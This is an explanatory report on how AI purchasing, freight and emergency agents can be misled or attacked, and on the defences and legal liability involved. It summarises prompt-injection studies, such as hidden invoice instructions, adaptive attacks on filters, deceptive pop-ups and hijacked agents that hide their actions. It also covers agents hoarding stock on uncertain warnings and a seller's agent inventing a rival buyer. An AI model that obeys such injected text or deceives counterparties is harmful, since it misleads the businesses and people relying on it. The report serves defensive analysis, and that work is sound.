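Here α is the harm from one surplus generator divided by the benefit of one useful generator. If α is 1, the cut-off is 15. A town that needs 14 prefers 10, because 20 would leave it with 6 surplus generators. A town that needs 16 prefers 20. Each gets the amount it would have chosen, so neither has a reason to lie. If α is 5, the cut-off rises to 18.3, so fewer towns take more than they need.

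Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 situations with three recipients. Their score is roughly the share of its need that the worst-served recipient can expect to receive, with 100% meaning that everyone gets enough. They tested the rule that would be best if everyone were honest, but let the recipients lie. On average, lying lowered the score by 36.4 points when the stock was 40% of the expected need, and by 34.0 points when it was 60%. Lying mattered less when stock was very low, because the rule limits even the largest requests, and when stock was plentiful, because recipients get what they need anyway.

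A planner that switched to the best truthful rule recovered only part of this loss. It gained an average of 12.0 points when needs were fairly predictable and surplus was a small burden, and 7.9 points when needs varied more. These averages include situations where lying hardly mattered, so they can't be compared directly with the losses of 34 and 36 points.

In practice, two of the model's assumptions could fail. An armed group that can sell surplus food always wants more, so it would claim the full cap whatever people needed. The planner also has to set the cap from estimates of likely need, and if officials have been distorting the hunger surveys behind those estimates, they have influenced the cap before they ask for anything.

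### Why a lottery can reduce lying

Li and Qiu study claimants who can make their cases look stronger with some effort, for example by forging documents. The planner wants to help the strongest cases, but also to limit the effort that claimants waste on exaggeration. Li and Qiu prove that if there are enough claimants, the planner does better by leaving some decisions to chance.

Suppose a generator is worth $10,000 to a clinic, and every clinic that applies with a need score of at least 70 gets one. Forging enough evidence to add 10 points costs $2,000. A clinic with a score of 60 would gain $8,000 by cheating, and if enough clinics did so, the cut-off would rise and honest clinics might have to cheat too. Now suppose the planner holds a lottery for clinics near the cut-off, in which 10 extra points raise the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The forged evidence is then worth only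 $1,500, which is less than it costs.

The lottery will sometimes give a generator to a clinic that needs it slightly less than another does. In a large programme this does little harm, because the claimants around the cut-off have almost equally strong cases. Claimants ranked just above this group also benefit, because they no longer have to exaggerate to stay ahead.

Li and Qiu's model is meant for public housing, procurement and research grants rather than disaster relief, and their result depends on lying being expensive. If a clinic can raise its score by typing a bigger number, even a small improvement in its chances makes lying worthwhile. Only a lottery with equal odds would then remove the incentive to lie, and it would ignore need.

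### How agents respond to an uncertain warning

People often have to act on a warning before they know whether it is right. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested how AI agents do this in a version of the Beer Game. A factory overseas ships goods through a port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. A separate agent places each company's orders.

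On day 11, all four agents receive a warning that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The stated odds are always correct. If the port closes, it stays shut from day 17 to day 19. An order takes four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock in time only by ordering on day 11 or 12.

Joo and colleagues compared the agents with a formula that raises the importer's target stock by the expected shortage. A closure cuts off about 12 units, so a warning of a 50% chance of closure raises the target by 6. The table shows results over ten sequences of customer demand. For cases where an update raised the risk, it gives the extra orders the agents placed between the first warning and the update, as a multiple of the formula's extra orders.

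| Model | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders | Average cost added by warnings | Cost added when the port stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | 17 | 28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | 26 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | 62 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | 169 | 149 |

On average, all four chains would have done better without the warnings. For Terra and Sol the difference could be chance, but the Opus and Sonnet chains had higher costs with the warnings in all ten sequences. A warning can still help slightly. A version of the formula with half as much extra stock reduced costs by about 8 on the same sequences.

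Three of the models ordered too much, even at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port doesn't supply directly. Sonnet's wholesaler drew stock away from the importer, the company that most needed it. Sonnet's importer also ordered more while the port was shut. This resembles shortage gaming, but a forecast was enough to trigger it.

False alarms, in which the port stayed open, caused between 44% and 90% of the total loss, depending on the model. An interested party that issued a convincing false warning might therefore do damage on the scale shown in the table's last column. A wholesaler with a full warehouse could profit from the rush to buy. Joo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues, who simulated a drug supply chain and found that early shortage alerts more than doubled stockpiling by AI buyers while the total supply hardly changed.

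Models can also underreact. In another study that Joo and colleagues cite, models read hurricane forecasts for a port and often set the alert level too low. Joo and colleagues' own experiment used one wording of the instructions and a low setting for reasoning effort, so other set-ups could produce different results.

No study cited here tested an attack on an AI agent handling emergency calls, dispatch, evacuation or relief. The typhoon experiment comes closest, but its warnings were honest and its companies were ordinary businesses. Agencies and vendors may have run private tests. We can't use the success rates from purchasing and coding experiments to estimate how often attacks would succeed in an emergency, because the agents in those experiments faced different information and deadlines.

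### What it costs to check

Suppose the agent in the flood receives reports of closed roads. If it believes a false report, a truck takes a needless 40-minute detour. Checking a report takes 10 minutes, and the truck has to wait. Over many reports, checking saves time whenever:

share of reports that are false × 40 minutes > 10 minutes

So it pays to check once more than a quarter of the reports are false.

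An attacker who sends false reports causes errors if the agent believes them and delay if it checks them. Suppose each false report the agent believes wastes 40 minutes, and each check takes 10. If 2 of 20 reports are false, believing them all wastes 80 minutes and checking them all takes 200, so the agent should believe them. If an attacker then sends 10 more false reports, believing all 30 wastes 480 minutes and checking them all takes 300. The agent should now check, but even if it catches every false report, it loses 220 minutes more than before the attack.

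The delay could be much longer than 10 minutes per truck, because if one dispatcher makes all the checks, the last truck waits five hours. The calculation also treats every minute as equally important. For an ambulance going to someone whose heart has stopped, waiting 10 minutes for a check could be as deadly as a 40-minute detour.

Checks in hunger monitoring can be very slow. A classification can involve up to 100 analysts and many rounds of review. The IPC's global programme manager told Devex that its designers chose this process to keep politics out. An Oxfam adviser argued in the same article that donors should act sooner, and that the classification doesn't come too late. If she is right, an agency can keep slow checks on the final classification, as long as it sends some food earlier on weaker evidence.

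An attacker can also overload a service without sending it any false reports. Late on 7 April 2017, someone set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas, Texas, which normally warn of severe weather. City officials said the attacker had used radio signals, according to My9NJ's *Radio signals used to set off Dallas tornado sirens*. CBS News' *Dallas Emergency Siren System Hacked* reports that the sirens sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, until officials shut the system down.

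Many residents called 911 to ask what was happening. Some feared a violent attack, according to *Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas* (Morris, 2017). The city received more than 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., twice the usual number for the whole night. Anyone with a real emergency had to wait in the same queue, and The Next Web (2017) reports waits of up to six minutes. The city aimed to answer 90% of calls within 10 seconds.

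These callers were honest, so a system designed to detect liars would not have helped. A tool like the one in New Orleans might have helped by telling people who called about the sirens that they were a false alarm, and passing all other callers to an operator. This is a good argument for using AI in emergency calls, provided that an attacker can't make the tool treat a real alarm as false.

### When the warning system goes silent

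An attack can also stop real warnings from going out. Many American cities and counties used CodeRED to alert residents to floods, fires and gas leaks. In November 2025 the criminal group Inc Ransom attacked the company that ran it. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US* reports that the group said it got into the company's systems on 1 November and encrypted files on 10 November, and suggested that talks failed because the company would pay only $100,000. Local governments in more than a dozen states reported disruption, and the company permanently shut down the old platform.

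Beltrami County, Minnesota, had used CodeRED for 12 years. In *CodeRED Decommissioned* (Muller, 2025), the county's emergency manager explains that authorities using the platform also lost access to the federal warning system. The county could still post on Facebook, use radio and television, or, more slowly, ask the state to send alerts to mobile phones. It had no way to warn people by phone call.

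The criminals apparently wanted money, and the lost warnings were a side effect. But they disrupted emergency alerts across much of the country by breaking into just one company. If many emergency services bought their AI agents from one vendor, an attacker could disrupt dispatch the same way. The stolen data may also have included account passwords, and Beltrami County told residents to cut off any CodeRED message sent in the county's name. Residents who did so would have missed even a true warning sent through the old system.

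## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Defences that limit what an agent can do have worked much better in tests than defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text. The best stopped every attack in one standard test, but agents using it completed fewer of their ordinary tasks. These limits can't stop a supplier from lying about its stock or a vendor from favouring a sponsor, so a company needs other measures against both.

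### Filters and training

The cheapest defences against prompt injection don't change the agent's design. A company can run a filter that looks for hostile text, add instructions that help the model distinguish its principal's request from outside material, or choose a model whose developer has trained it to resist. All of these do well against a fixed list of known attacks, but an attacker whose first attempt fails can write a new one.

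Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. Two methods of making the principal's request stand out let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the tailored ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%.

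These attackers had plenty of computing power and could often see how close they were to succeeding, for example from a filter's score. A criminal who emails invoices to a supermarket gets much less feedback, but could buy the same filter and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they stop careless attacks and cost little to run.

Newer defences for agents that use web browsers did no better. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 defended set-ups on copies of shopping, travel and news sites that displayed a hostile pop-up. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten attempts per page. On average, about 92% of the attacks succeeded, meaning the agent typed into a fake sign-in page, granted a permission or downloaded a file. Defences that examined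 only the picture of the page had little to detect, because the pop-ups looked like ordinary notices and the danger was in where their buttons led.

The most resistant models do much better than these figures suggest, at least on a single attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could read the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which real criminals usually can't. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so entrants did not run out of attacks that worked. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and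 sending 200 emails costs almost nothing.

### Planning before reading

A company can instead assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model that reads it, and make sure that this model can't do much. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on an idea of Simon Willison's and splits the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design. Applied to the supermarket's invoices, it would work like this:

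1. A manager asks the system to pay this week's invoices. The planning model reads only this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts the supplier and amount from each, looks up the supplier's bank account and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
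3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to a second model, known as the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or an amount.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits the tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. One policy might allow payments only to accounts from the verified supplier record, never to an account that came from an email.

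Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction for the agent to email out the customer list. The quarantined model may well be fooled, but it has no way to send email, and the plan contains no step that does. Rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker, because the planning model never reads it. An adaptive attacker is therefore less of a threat to CaMeL than to a filter.

The criminal can still supply false information. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of actions, which the plan fixes, from the values used in them, which outside text can still influence. If an invoice lists $9,000 for a $900 order, the quarantined model will report $9,000. The tags show that the figure came from the supplier but not that it is wrong. To catch the false figure, the company needs a policy that compares the invoice with the order.

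The separation also fails if the manager tells the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL, without its policy checks, in which the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and an attacker's instructions got through. A purchasing manager who tells the agent to "do whatever the supplier's email asks" would create the same vulnerability.

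### Keeping the tags when agents hand over work

CaMeL protects a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that a group of agents can still fail when every agent uses CaMeL. In its test system, a coordinating agent asked one agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database and another to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction. The first two agents handled it safely as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

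The supermarket's invoice agents failed in much the same way, when a criminal's bank details reached one of them as a message from a colleague. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by splitting each request into an instruction and a separate part for any values that came from tools, with their tags. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool.

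They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tasks among several agents. AgentDojo is a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, out of 949 attacked tasks for each model and design.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Tags kept at hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
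| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Two older models account for most of the average without CaMeL. Flash Lite's low rate probably reflects limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may be due more to the benchmark's attacks than to the model. The zeros in the last column are more convincing because they have a structural explanation.

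The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent takes orders from one superior, so it doesn't yet apply to agents that deal with each other as equals or share a record. In some programs with branches, the interpreter can also fail to track where a value came from. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan the agent follows.

### The tasks lost

An agent that has to plan before it reads can't change its plan when it learns something unexpected. If an invoice mentions that half the crates went back to the farm, an ordinary agent can look for the credit note. A CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for returns. In some of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the plan continued unchanged.

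On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Keeping the tags at hand-overs lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. These losses may therefore keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

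Other accounts of how CaMeL affects task completion differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that the original CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks at "comparable task performance". In the reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies and saw almost no successful attacks, so the two teams presumably tested different kinds of attack. The same paper reports near-perfect security with no loss of tasks for another design, called Randori. If other teams can reproduce that result, the trade-off between security and task completion may be less severe than CaMeL's results suggest.

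Some of the waste comes from finding a forbidden step too late. CaMeL checks its policies as the plan runs, so an agent may work for an hour before the interpreter refuses the last action. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software maps every path the plan could take and tests each one against rules about order, such as "no final payment before a delivery count". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it includes paths that would never occur.

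### Permissions, signatures and mandates

Even without CaMeL, a company can limit the damage by giving each agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that pays one farm for one delivery doesn't need permission to pay anyone else. The Binance thieves would have got less out of the company's AI tool if the tool hadn't had access to the deployment token.

Like the profit check for negotiating agents, these limits have to sit in ordinary software outside the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a system for tasks that agents delegate to each other. On AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the limits lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 points. That figure assumes a person is available to approve certain blocked actions. The approvals were simulated, so the figure leaves out the cost of that person's time.

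Signed identities protect against impersonation. A thief posing as a reputable carrier can't produce the carrier's digital signature without its secret key, so an agent that requires a valid signature would reject the thief. This works only if whoever issued the key checked the carrier properly and nobody has stolen the key.

A payment mandate applies the same technique to spending. The principal signs a statement that its agent may pay, say, up to $5,000 to a named farm before Friday, and the bank checks every payment against it. A hijacked agent can then waste at most $5,000, and only on that farm. The mandate doesn't stop the agent from accepting a bad deal within the limit.

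Mandates become harder to enforce when agents delegate. Yang and colleagues review several systems that attach the user's original purpose to each hand-over, so that an agent can't pass on more authority than it received. They consider two problems unsolved. The purpose can get lost when an agent rewrites a request in its own words, and cancelling a permission may come too late if other agents have already received copies of it.

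### Checking against independent records

A tag can prove that the farm itself confirmed 500 crates, but the warehouse has to count them to prove that 500 arrived. Accountants have long compared the order, the delivery record and the invoice before paying, and an agent can do the same for every delivery. This check would have caught the short delivery of ibuprofen in E-Commerce Bench.

The count has to come from someone who doesn't gain by changing it, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. If the farm's own driver enters the count, it is only another claim by the farm. For a change of bank account, the independent record is the telephone number the company already had on file, not the one on the new invoice.

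Different lies have to be checked against different records. A supplier that can see a shop's till data can tell if the shop exaggerates its needs. A truthful allocation rule, under which shops gain nothing by lying, makes that check unnecessary, at least when the supplier knows who its customers are. The farm's false confirmation is harder to guard against, because the crates are counted only after the shops have planned around 500 of them. The supermarket can refuse to pay for the missing 200, but it can't fill its shelves in time. It could look for earlier evidence, such as the farm's largest past delivery, but that would cast doubt on a farm that had honestly expanded.

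### Choosing among agents' answers

When several agents do the same job, a company can compare their answers. Resilient averaging does this for numbers. For written answers, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose choosing the answer that most resembles the others. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar each pair is. An answer's score is its total similarity to its closest neighbours, where

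number of neighbours = agents − possible liars − 2

With ten agents and up to two liars, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the six answers most like it. Suppose the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the two liars give identical answers, and a false answer has a similarity of 0.5 to an honest one. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A false answer loses because it scores only 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, where the 1 comes from the other false answer and the rest from five honest ones.

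In tests with two of ten agents lying, attacks on this rule almost never succeeded, even when the attacker knew the rule and had seen the honest answers. The same attacker succeeded up to 100% of the time against other ways of combining answers. Jo and Park's scoring method failed in at least 90% of cases. Its scorers were honest, but the attacker wrote the false answers to get high scores from them.

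The rule needs an honest majority, and running ten agents for each job costs about ten times as much as running one. The rule may also be weaker for purchase orders than for the education, finance, health, law and news tasks in the test. Software that compares general meaning rates an order for 300 crates and an otherwise identical order for 500 as nearly the same, so a false order could score almost as well as a true one. A company would do better to extract the quantities and compare them as numbers.

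### A market with a guaranteed exchange

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared ways of protecting traders from each other. In the simulation, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. After agreeing to a trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing. Simple scripted cheats joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table gives an honest agent's average total gain over 200 rounds.

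| Trading rule | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral party completes the exchange if both sides choose to use it | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop partners and request new ones | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Agents can only talk | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts with penalties | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| A court hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
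| Agents pay to punish others | 685 |

Four of the seven added rules did worse than talk alone. Contracts took so many steps that the agents made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. Few agents would pay to punish cheats when others might do it for them. Mediation was free and took one extra action, and neither side could cheat once both had chosen it.

Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats in the mediated market with AI adversaries, whose instructions they rewrote six times. The strongest version reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3%, to 1,350. These adversaries mixed true facts about past trades with accusations that nobody could check, and they kept honest agents busy with worthless offers. In the 50 rounds after the adversaries first appeared, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than when the cheats were scripted.

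The 13.3% measures how much more damage the clever cheats did than the simple ones, not the total damage from cheating. It is also rough, because each version ran only once. The first version of the adversary raised honest agents' gains by 14%, so chance or side effects can move the result by as much as the strongest attack did. The other trading rules were never tested against the AI adversaries, and mediation's lead might have changed if they had been.

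The closest thing to mediation in real trade is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The simulated mediator charged nothing and couldn't lie or make mistakes. Every unit of a good in the simulation was also identical, so traders couldn't deliver faulty goods, which was the scam that took the most money in E-Commerce Bench.

### A cap on payments to new suppliers

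Most of these measures work better in combination. Suppose a supermarket's payment software lets a new supplier receive at most $2,000 before the warehouse has confirmed a delivery. A fraudster who takes the money, disappears and returns under a fresh name earns, each time:

profit = $2,000 − cost of a new identity

If a registered company, a bank account and a website cost $150 in total, a fraudster makes $1,850 from each name and $37,000 from 20 names. The cap limits how much the supermarket loses to each name, but not how much it loses to a fraudster who uses many. The fraud becomes unprofitable only when a new identity costs $2,000 or more.

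That break-even point rises if a fraudster can use the same identity to cheat several buyers at once. Collecting $2,000 from each of five supermarkets before any of them notices would earn the fraudster $10,000. To limit this, the buyers would have to share one cap, or at least warn each other quickly.

The cap also limits an honest farm with no record and no savings. If the farm sells tomatoes for $10 a crate and spends $6 to supply each one, it needs $3,000 before it can deliver the 500 crates the supermarket wants. A $2,000 advance covers only 333. An established rival that gets the full $5,000 in advance can fill the whole order, so the cap protects existing suppliers from competition as well as the supermarket from fraud.

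The supermarket could ask for a refundable deposit of $1,850 for each new identity. Together with the $150 set-up cost, this removes the fraudster's profit. But paying the deposit leaves the honest farm with only $150 of its advance, enough for 25 crates. A better check is easy for a real farm to pass but hard for a fake one, such as a visit from an inspector. The visit may take the farmer half an hour, while a fraudster would need a field of tomatoes for every new identity.

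The cap shouldn't rise too fast after the first confirmed delivery either. If one honest order unlocks a $10,000 advance, a patient fraudster will fill that order at a profit, then take the advance and disappear. To deter this, the advance has to stay below what the supplier would lose by cheating, which is the cost of a new identity plus the profit it could expect from future orders.

### When a person has to approve

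Human approval helps most when the decision is rare and expensive and the person can check something the agent can't. For example, a manager can phone a farm to confirm its new bank account. Approval based only on the agent's summary mostly adds delay, although the toner experiment suggested that reading the agent's explanation can catch some problems.

A hijacked agent may hide what it has done. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which attacks generally had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and thousands succeeded. The agent's full log would show what it had done, but the researchers consider such logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively. The approval screen should therefore take its facts from ordinary software rather than from the agent. For a payment, it could show the account number, where that number came from and when it last changed.

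The other difficulty is the number of orders to check. A company with 10,000 orders a year handles about 40 each working day. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is one employee's whole day. An employee with only an hour would have 90 seconds for each order. The company could instead require approval only for new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large orders. If that leaves four orders a day, checking them takes 40 minutes, but criminals would then have a reason to keep fraudulent orders just below the size that requires approval.

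Managers are also under pressure to check quickly. A ten-minute check would use up about half the time that C.H. Robinson's agents save on each quote, and in an emergency even a short wait can be too long. None of the studies cited here measured how much less carefully people check agents' decisions as the number of requests grows, so companies have little evidence for deciding how many requests to send each manager.

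### Cleaning up afterwards

Stopping an attack doesn't undo it, as the invoice example showed. To recover, according to Yang and colleagues, a company has to find the false records, trace and cancel any permissions that the attack passed on, repair the records and check that the system is safe again.

Provenance tags would make the first step much easier. If every entry in the supplier record is tagged with its source, the supermarket can search for everything that came from the criminal's invoice. Without tags, somebody has to use logs to work out which entries came from it. Of the 20 evaluations in the survey that examined full logs, only one recorded which events depended on which others.

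It is easier to stop a false entry before it reaches the shared record. The supermarket could hold new bank details for two days before using them, to give the farm time to object. This would cause little disruption, since farms rarely change banks. But a company can block one route and leave another open. If the invoice agent has a filter but the agent that reads delivery notes can write to the same record, a criminal can send a delivery note instead.

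### Which routes have a strong defence

The table rates the best defence available for each route, assuming that the company sets it up properly.

| Route | Best defence | Strength | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated orders for scarce goods | A truthful allocation rule | Strong if the supplier knows its customers | Second accounts, retailers that gain from a rival's shortage |
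| False claims about stock or capacity | Payment after an independent count | Partial | The shortage itself |
| Hard bargaining | Price limits outside the model, bids opened together | Partial | Poor deals within the limits |
| Fraudulent suppliers | Capped advances, escrow, signed identities, inspection | Partial | Hidden defects, patient fraudsters |
| Hostile text that gives orders | Plans made before reading, tags, narrow permissions | Strong for routine tasks | False values, tasks nobody can plan in advance |
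| A dishonest member of a group | Comparing independent answers | Partial | Facts only one member can see, sources that all members share |
| Bias from the vendor | Saved bids, tests with suppliers' names hidden | Weak | Small preferences |
| Collusion through a shared vendor | No tested defence among the studies cited here | None | Prices that rise without any agreement |

CaMeL doesn't help with the last two routes because it depends on the planning model and its standing instructions being trustworthy, and the vendor may supply both. If the vendor has set that model to prefer a sponsor, the interpreter will carry out the biased plan. A company can reduce this risk by ranking the bids with its own software and using the agent only to collect them, but it then loses some of the judgement it bought the agent to provide.

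## Who is responsible when agents from different organisations fail?

A company generally has to honour the orders its AI agent places, even if nobody at the company saw them. But when an order involves several organisations, each holds only part of the record, and usually none can undo the order alone. Most new AI laws don't cover ordinary purchasing and freight agents.

### One order, four organisations

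Suppose the supermarket chain's purchasing agent runs on an outside developer's model and deals with a farm's sales agent through a freight platform, which carries the agents' messages and books the trucks. The chain wants 500 crates of tomatoes at $10 each. A manager sets the agent's spending limit at $10,000 by mistake and lowers it to $5,000 the next day, but the agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began. The farm's agent then says that a rival chain is about to buy the rest of the crop. This is false, and nobody at the farm told the agent to say it. The supermarket's agent orders 900 crates for $9,000, and the platform charges $1,800 to deliver them.

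The outdated limit comes from an example by Reid and colleagues, in which a company's agent is buying server hardware. Tomatoes make the problem more urgent. When the manager notices the order, the crates are already on the road. The supermarket sells 500 and passes the other 400 to a cannery for $3 each:

loss = 400 × ($10 price + $2 freight − $3 resale) = $3,600

| Organisation | What its records show | What it can reverse alone | Who bears the loss |
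|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Its agent's offers, the change of limit | Future orders | All $3,600, unless it has a claim against somebody else |
| Farm | How its agent came to mention a rival buyer | Nothing, though it can agree to cancel | Some or all, if a court blames the false claim |
| Freight platform | The messages and the booking | Trucks that haven't left, if its terms allow | Usually little, under its terms |
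| Model developer | The text its model read and wrote, if it keeps this | Nothing | Usually little, under its terms |

### Does the order bind the supermarket?

A company is probably bound by the contracts its AI agents make. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted, two companies' software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing. Courts had reached similar results earlier. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had wrongly reinstated.

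In law, an agent is normally a person or company that acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The supermarket therefore can't argue that its software exceeded its authority and is itself responsible for the order. Even a human buyer who broke a private spending limit could bind the supermarket if it had given the farm good reason to think the buyer had authority. In this case, the farm couldn't see that the limit had changed.

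An obvious mistake can release a company from a contract. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, a Singapore case from the early 2000s, an online shop listed a S$3,854 printer at S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606. The courts let the shop refuse to deliver because the buyers knew the price was wrong. But an order for 900 crates at the usual price would look normal to a farm that has never seen the supermarket's forecasts.

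The closest case involving two machines is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its price data, and B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The court held that the cancellation broke Quoine's contract with B2C2, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. A freight platform that cancelled the tomato order to help the supermarket could be liable in the same way.

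To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, most of the judges looked at what its programmer knew when he wrote the program. That made sense because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. But nobody at the farm wrote the sentence about a rival buyer or could have predicted it. If courts applied the same test to a language model, they might find that nobody knew about the lie, and a seller could benefit from its agent's lies without committing fraud.

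The supermarket could also try to cancel the contract without proving fraud. American law generally allows this if the buyer agreed because of an important false statement and relied on it reasonably. The farm would have trouble disowning the statement. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, the case was a small consumer claim, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. A judge might also find the supermarket's reliance unreasonable because a professional buyer should expect sellers to invent rivals.

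The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) addresses unexpected actions more directly. If a company could not reasonably have expected what its system did, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party can't rely on that action. This might help a company whose agent agrees to something absurd, but it would help less with 900 ordinary crates. A model law also has no force until a country adopts it.

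### Who pays in the end

If the contract stands, the supermarket has to try to recover its $3,600 from someone else. Its contract with the model developer probably limits what it can claim, and the developer could argue that the supermarket failed to check the limit again before the purchase. The platform could argue that it delivered what the agents ordered.

Product liability law offers businesses little help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, such as someone injured by a faulty AI product. It also excludes damage to property used solely for business. A supermarket left with too many tomatoes therefore couldn't claim. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over harm from AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

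In practice, then, the contracts determine who bears the loss. Large buyers can negotiate those contracts, while a small farm usually has to accept the platform's standard terms. If an agent misleads the farm, the farm may already have agreed to bear the loss.

### Putting the record together

People need to know what happened before they can argue about blame. In the tomato case, the supermarket's log shows that the limit changed but not why the farm's agent mentioned a rival. The farm's log may show why, but the farm has a strong incentive not to volunteer it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, because each organisation's records stop at its own boundary.

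An investigation can fail in three ways. The record may be incomplete, or it may be so long that nobody can tell which step mattered. Better logs can fix both of these problems. They can't fix the third, which is that there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

To join the logs, they propose that the organisations share a way of identifying agents and a log that shows any tampering. Each organisation would also sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature would stop the farm from producing a different version after the dispute begins, though it wouldn't guarantee that the record was true.

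The organisations also have to connect each agent to a person who answers for it. This fails if several employees' agents use one shared account, or if one agent serves several people and nobody records whose request it was handling. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that a company doesn't have to identify the faulty step before anyone takes charge. For example, the supermarket could make its head of purchasing answerable for every order above $5,000, whatever the logs later show.

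### Less control at every tier

The Australian government commissioned Reid and colleagues to map these risks and identify who can act on them. They found that a company can do less about them on its own as its agents move from working within one organisation to working across several under common rules, and then in open networks.

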